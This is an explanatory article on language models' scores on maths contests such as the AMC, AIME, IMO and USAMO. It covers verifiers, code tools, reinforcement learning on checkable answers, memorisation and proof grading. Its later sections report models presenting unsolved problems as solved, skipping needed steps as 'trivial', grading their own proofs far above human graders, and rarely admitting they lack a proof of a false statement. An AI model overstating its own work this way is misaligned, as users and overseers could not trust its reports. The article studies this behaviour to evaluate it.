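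Majority voting, which takes the model's most common answer, got only a third of the AMC questions right. Voting is good at correcting careless slips, because slips tend to scatter over different answers while correct solutions agree. So GPT-4's low scores were not mainly due to slips in an otherwise sound method. Yet on about half of the questions, the verifier picked out a solution with the right answer from the hundred. Its gain over voting was 20 percentage points on the AMC, compared with 5 to 8 on the AP exams.

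Some correct solutions were very rare. One MATH problem asks for the value of tan 100° + 4 sin 100°, which is −√3. Only about one attempt in a thousand succeeded, because it is hard to see which trigonometric identities will help, but the verifier found a valid solution among 1,860 attempts. Lightman and colleagues picked this example for display. On a sample of 500 MATH problems, the same method solved 78.2 percent.

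Whether a model can solve a problem that it gets right once in a thousand tries depends partly on what "solve" means. The successful attempt was a long chain of correct steps, which a system does not produce by blind chance. But a student who handed in a thousand solutions, only one of them correct, would not have shown that they knew which one was correct.

The verifier could also accept a wrong solution. In one problem, Alice moves a random ball from her bag, which holds five balls of different colours, into Bob's identical bag. Bob then moves a random ball back, and the task is to find the probability that the two bags end up with the same contents. Bob draws from six balls, two of which are the colour Alice moved, so the answer is 2/6, or 1/3. The model overlooked the second ball and answered 1/6, and the verifier accepted the solution.

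### Giving GPT-4 a computer

In August 2023, *Solving Challenging Math Word Problems* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues) reported large gains on the MATH benchmark from letting GPT-4 use Code Interpreter. It did not test GPT-4 on AMC exams.

| Method | MATH problems solved (percent) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 42.2 |
| GPT-4 with written working | 50.4 |
| GPT-4 with the best earlier prompting method | 53.9 |
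| GPT-4 with Code Interpreter | 69.7 |
| The same, checking its answers in words | 69.3 |
| The same, checking its answers with code | 73.5 |
| Code checks and a weighted vote over 16 attempts | 84.3 |

The first three rows alone show how much the procedure matters. AGIEval, the exam collection behind the sceptics' gaokao figures, had put GPT-4 at 25 percent on MATH when it wrote out its working, half the figure Zhou and colleagues list. The questions may not have been the same, but a gap that wide makes it risky to base an argument on either number.

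Allowing GPT-4 a single block of code in Code Interpreter raised its score by 6.9 points over a run with no code, mainly by improving the calculations. When it could use code freely, GPT-4 wrote short pieces between steps of its reasoning, read the output and changed its approach when a result was an error or made no sense. Zhou and colleagues then asked it to check its final answer with more code, and it reworked the solution if the check failed. Answers that had passed the check counted for more in the weighted vote.

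The benefit depended on the subject. Checking with code raised the score in number theory from 77 to 86 percent, but in geometry, which is also an AMC topic, it raised the score only from 53.4 to 54.0 percent.

A student with spare time can reread a solution and find the mistake. GPT-4 did not improve at all when it checked its work only in words, though it did when a program's output exposed an error. This counts against the view that it mainly needed more room to work on the AMC.

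### How much of the gain belonged to GPT-4

A sceptic can reply that these experiments tested something other than GPT-4, because Lightman and colleagues added mathematical training and a verifier trained on hundreds of thousands of human judgements. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) classes the verifier as a "post-training enhancement", meaning an addition made after a model's main training, and notes the significant cost of the labelling. However, the labels only taught the verifier to recognise good steps. The model writing the solutions still had to produce those steps, and it did so on recent questions that were not in its training data.

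The objection is stronger against code, which can replace the idea that a problem was meant to test. AMC contestants can't use even a calculator, but a short program can go through all 13 × 11 × 9 × 7 × 5 × 3 = 135,135 ways to split the numbers from 1 to 14 into pairs and count the 144 in which each larger number is at least twice the smaller. The program doesn't need the fact that each number from 1 to 7 must be paired with one from 8 to 14.

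Students taking the AMC have scratch paper and 75 minutes, and they can abandon a bad approach or return to a question later. GPT-4 had less opportunity to recover from a mistake because it wrote a single explanation straight through. Its successor had much more opportunity than students do, with a hundred attempts and a trained judge, but it still got 47 percent of the AMC questions wrong. Its score of 80 would have been 13 points below the 2022 AIME cutoff.

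## What later models scored on the AMC, AIME and IMO

Microsoft tested phi-4, a small language model, on four new AMC papers released in November 2024. It had finished collecting phi-4's training data before then, so the model could not have memorised the questions. According to the *Phi-4 Technical Report*, the prompt explained the scoring rule and allowed the answer "blank", an option OpenAI had not given GPT-4. Microsoft ran each model many times at temperature 0.5 and averaged the scores, though the report gives 100 runs in one place and 10 per question in another. Models often failed to mark their final choice as instructed, so Microsoft used OpenAI's GPT-4o to extract the letter from each solution.

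Phi-4 averaged 91.8 points out of 150 and Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 averaged 89.8, according to Maginative's *Phi-4*. QwQ, a reasoning model from the Qwen team, averaged 124.5. Because blanks earn some credit, these scores give only a range for the number of right answers. Phi-4 must have got about 12 to 15 of the 25 questions right on an average paper, and QwQ about 19 to 21. GPT-4 had got 5 right on the AMC 10 and 10 on the AMC 12.

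Like GPT-4, phi-4 had no verifier or vote to choose among its attempts, so a single attempt at a multiple-choice test doesn't limit every language model to 30 or 60 points. This weakens the complaint about OpenAI's procedure, although phi-4 may have had more room for its working. QwQ scored 33 points higher than phi-4, partly because it used four times as many tokens. It was also more than twice the size. The Qwen team released QwQ in the same month as the tests, so it is less certain that the questions were new to it.

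Testers have since moved on to harder contests. On MathArena, a testing platform run by researchers in Zurich and Sofia, the closest contest to the AMC is the 2025 Kangaroo, a multiple-choice contest for middle-school students. MathArena gives each question to the model as a single image. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the platform, reports scores of 94.9 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 72.3 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Models often made mistakes when they had to reason about a picture that they could not first put into words.

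### The AIME and IMO results

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives single-attempt scores on the 2024 AIME for the company's own model and two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1. Two independent testers, MathArena and Vals AI (2026), provide test results for 2026.

At the 2025 IMO, Google DeepMind (2025) submitted its model's proofs to the official graders. OpenAI announced its own result (Dawn, 2025) and had former medallists mark its proofs, according to Particle.news' *DeepMind and OpenAI AI Models Earn Gold Medal Scores*. The blogger Simon Willison noted that neither model had tools or internet access.

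Chen (2026) reported the first perfect score a year later, in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*. The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* reports a second perfect score, by Huawei. InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026) describes the test conditions and a separate test by Deedy Das, a partner at an American investment firm.

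| Result published | Contest | System | Score | Attempts, tools and grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | AIME 2024 | GPT-4o | 9.3% | Single attempt, checked against the answer key |
| January 2025 | AIME 2024 | o1 | 79.2% | Single attempt, checked against the answer key |
| January 2025 | AIME 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | Single attempt, checked against the answer key |
| April 2026 | AIME | Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 96.7% | Vals AI ran the test |
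| April 2026 | AIME | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 98.1% | Vals AI ran the test |
| May 2026 | AIME 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 97% | MathArena ran the test and checked answers automatically |
| July 2024 | IMO 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | 4 of 6 problems | Experts translated the problems into formal language; up to three days of computing |
| July 2025 | IMO 2025 | Gemini Deep Think | 35 of 42 | No tools; contest time limit; IMO graders |
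| July 2025 | IMO 2025 | OpenAI experimental model | 35 of 42 | No tools; contest time limit; former medallists graded |
| July 2026 | IMO 2026 | RedNote's dots-note-3.0 | 42 of 42 | No human help; fixed deadline; IMO organisers graded |
| July 2026 | IMO 2026 | Huawei's Celia | 42 of 42 | Huawei announced the score |
| July 2026 | IMO 2026 | Four models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI | 42 of 42 each | Das ran the test and reported the scores |

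Five human contestants got full marks at the IMO in 2025, and seven of 666 did in 2026. By then, AI was also settling open research problems. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (May 2026) that an internal OpenAI model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which is about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart.

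### Training on checkable answers

GPT-4o had a single-attempt score of 9 percent on the AIME, and o1 scored 79 percent. DeepSeek described in detail how such a rise can happen. It trained a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, by reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards some outputs and the training makes them more likely. DeepSeek called the result R1-Zero because it had given the model no worked solutions to imitate at this stage.

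Each training step went as follows:

1. The model wrote 16 solutions to each of 32 questions.
2. A program gave each solution one reward for a correct final answer and another, with the same weight, for putting the working and the answer in the required format. For mathematics, the program compared the answer with the known one and ignored the working.
3. The program compared each solution with the other 15 for the same question by computing its advantage, (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation.
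4. The training made the text of solutions with a positive advantage more likely and that of the others less likely. Two limits kept the model from changing too much at once.

Without the format reward, if 4 of the 16 solutions are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right solution then has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one is right, its advantage is 3.87, so a rare success has a stronger effect on training. But if all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts would produce a right solution in only 1.6 percent of groups of 16.

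DeepSeek ran 10,400 of these steps. R1-Zero's average score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, and to 86.7 percent with a majority vote over 16 attempts. (*Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) gives 71.0 percent for a single attempt.) The solutions grew longer throughout. DeepSeek raised the length limit from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens after 8,200 steps, and both the score and solution length jumped.

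R1-Zero also began to check its work, try other approaches and write "wait" before going back over a step, although DeepSeek had not told it how to check itself. GPT-4 had gained nothing on MATH from checking its answers in words, so a model can seemingly learn this kind of self-checking without code or a verifier. R1-Zero's written working was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For the finished R1, DeepSeek added thousands of example solutions in a more conversational style and further rounds of training.

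### Was the ability already in the base model?

A rise like R1-Zero's could mean that training taught the model to solve new problems, or that it made the model reliably solve problems it had previously solved only occasionally. In the second case, an earlier model such as GPT-4 could have a good deal of ability despite a low score.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tried to separate the two by giving models many attempts at each problem. It used pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts gets the right answer. A model that solves a problem with probability p on each attempt has a pass@k of 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A model that solves every problem 1 percent of the time therefore scores 1 percent with one attempt and 72 percent with 128, while a model that always solves the same 60 percent of problems and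 never the rest scores 60 percent in both cases.

Yue and colleagues found much the same pattern in real models when they compared open base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning. The models in the mathematics tests had 7 to 32 billion parameters, which are the numbers adjusted during training. With one attempt per problem, the trained versions scored higher, in some cases by nearly 30 percentage points, but the base models caught up within tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On the Minerva problem set, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. They concluded that the training had made good solutions more frequent without adding new kinds, and had even narrowed the range of problems the models could solve.

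Guessing could inflate scores on this measure. The measure would be useless on the AMC, where random guesses among five options have a 97 percent chance of including the right answer within 16 attempts. Even on the AIME, random whole numbers from 0 to 999 would include the right answer about 64 percent of the time in 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the working for the hardest 2024 AIME questions that the models had got right. Of the six questions they could judge, the base model had at least one sound solution to five, and the trained model to four. Pure guessing is therefore unlikely to explain the results, though six questions is a very small sample.

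Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, reached a different result on long arithmetic problems they generated at random. After training with correct rewards, a model passed their estimate of its base model's ceiling. However, they estimated such ceilings from 16 attempts, and the base models in the earlier study often needed more than that to catch up. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that training with a curriculum can go beyond the base model. Starting with easier problems would at least help with the groups of 16 wrong solutions, from which a model learns nothing.

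Memorization may also partly explain why the base models succeeded when given many attempts. Most of the base models that Yue and colleagues tested on mathematics were from the Qwen2.5 family, and Wu and colleagues found that models in this family could reproduce part of the 2024 AIME from memory. But Yue and colleagues saw the same pattern in a Llama model and on programming tasks, where guessing is of little use, so memorization is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

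None of these experiments used GPT-4. The nearest counterpart is the verifier system that got about half of its AMC questions right, and OpenAI had given its model extra mathematical training. Training can also add abilities by other means. Yue and colleagues found that a model could solve a wider range of problems after distillation, which is training on solutions written by a stronger model. If a later model was trained this way, its score is weaker evidence of what its base model could do.

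### Memorised questions and fresh papers

Wu and colleagues tested whether models had memorised questions by giving them only the first part of each one. A model that can finish a question word for word has probably seen it before. The table shows the percentage of questions each model completed exactly from the first 60 percent of the text.

| Model | MATH (500 problems) | AMC (83) | AIME 2024 (30) | AIME 2025 (30) |
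|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 54.6 | 42.2 | 20.0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2 | 33.7 | 13.3 | 0 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 3.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Given part of each question, the two Qwen models completed six and four of the 30 questions from the 2024 AIME, but none from 2025. Mathematical skill is unlikely to explain the drop, since it should help about equally with both years. Some endings are easy to predict. Given 80 percent of the text, even the Llama model finished 10 percent of the 2025 questions, though it finished none when given 60 percent.

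Memorisation can also make a training method look better than it is. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a 50% chance of reward for any answer, right or wrong, and its MATH score still rose. On the newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards brought a reliable gain. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise traces the effect to memorisation shortcuts that the training activates. Wu and colleagues also attribute some of the MATH gain to the prompt format. The base model did worse when they wrapped each question in a chat template, so some of the apparent progress was the model getting used to the template.

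These results are a reason to distrust scores on old contests, including the 2024 AIME scores of models trained after the contest. They don't show that every such score is inflated, and DeepSeek's gain of 62 points came from a different base model. Questions from recent contests can also be public before a model comes out. The 2026 AIME took place in February, and OpenAI published its system card for GPT-5.5 in April.

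The IMO results are much harder to attribute to memorization. In 2026 the organisers gave companies the problems only after the human contestants had finished, and the companies had a fixed time to submit solutions. A model could have been trained on similar problems, as a well-prepared contestant is, but not on these six. Phi-4's AMC score is also hard to attribute to memorization, though the AMC problems are much easier.

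### From right answers to proofs

Arkoudas objected in 2023 that a correct answer doesn't necessarily come from correct reasoning. Reinforcement learning on final answers made this objection more pressing, since R1-Zero's program rewarded a correct number regardless of how the model reached it.

*Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models on the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), one of the two national olympiads that follow the AIME. Testing began in March 2025, within hours of the problems' release, and eventually covered 11 models. Each model tried all six problems four times. The graders were former members of national IMO teams or finalists for them, and two graded each problem independently.

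DeepSeek-R1, which had scored 79.8 percent on the 2024 AIME, averaged 2.0 points out of 42 on the USAMO. An updated version from May scored highest, with 12.6, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 10.3. Seven of the 11 models scored 2.0 or less. Having to write proofs does not explain the whole drop, because USAMO problems are also harder than AIME questions. But the graders found that the most common failure was flawed logic. Models skipped steps that needed an argument, calling them trivial, or checked a few small cases and asserted that the pattern always held, an approach that can earn full marks on the AIME.

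Some mistakes seemed to result directly from the training. One problem asked for all whole numbers with a certain property. QwQ correctly derived that every even number qualified, but then gave only 2 as its final answer, in the box that such training requires. The models also almost always presented the problem as solved, whereas human contestants usually know when they have not solved it.

Four months later, two experimental models wrote full proofs for five of the six IMO problems. The official graders found most of Google DeepMind's proofs easy to follow. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and that the sixth was far harder than anything it had solved, so the advance may have been smaller than it looked. On Epoch AI's difficulty scale, based on olympiad experts' ratings, public models solved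 over 95 percent of problems rated up to 5, and GPT-5 solved more than 67 percent of those rated 6 to 7. Epoch AI attributes the remaining gap to reliability.

By 2026, models' scores on proofs had largely caught up with their scores on final answers in school contests. GPT-5.5 scored 98.2 percent on the 2026 USAMO and GPT-5.4 scored 95.2 percent, according to *Beyond Benchmarks*. MathArena graded these tests with a jury of language models, then had people review every solution. Human review mattered less than it would have a year earlier, when o3-mini gave its own proofs 19.5 points and human graders gave them 0.9. GPT-5.4's grades were within one percentage point of the final human grades for the three models compared. Gemini 3.1 Pro graded its own work at 85.7 percent, while people gave it 74.4 percent.

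However, every problem in these contests has a solution, and a contestant asked to prove a statement can assume it is true. MathArena altered results from recent research papers to make them false, then asked models to prove them. A response passed if it identified the statement as false or acknowledged that the model had no proof. GPT-5.5 passed 72 percent of the time. GPT-5.4, which had written nearly perfect olympiad proofs, passed 38 percent of the time, and Claude Opus 4.6 less than 5 percent.
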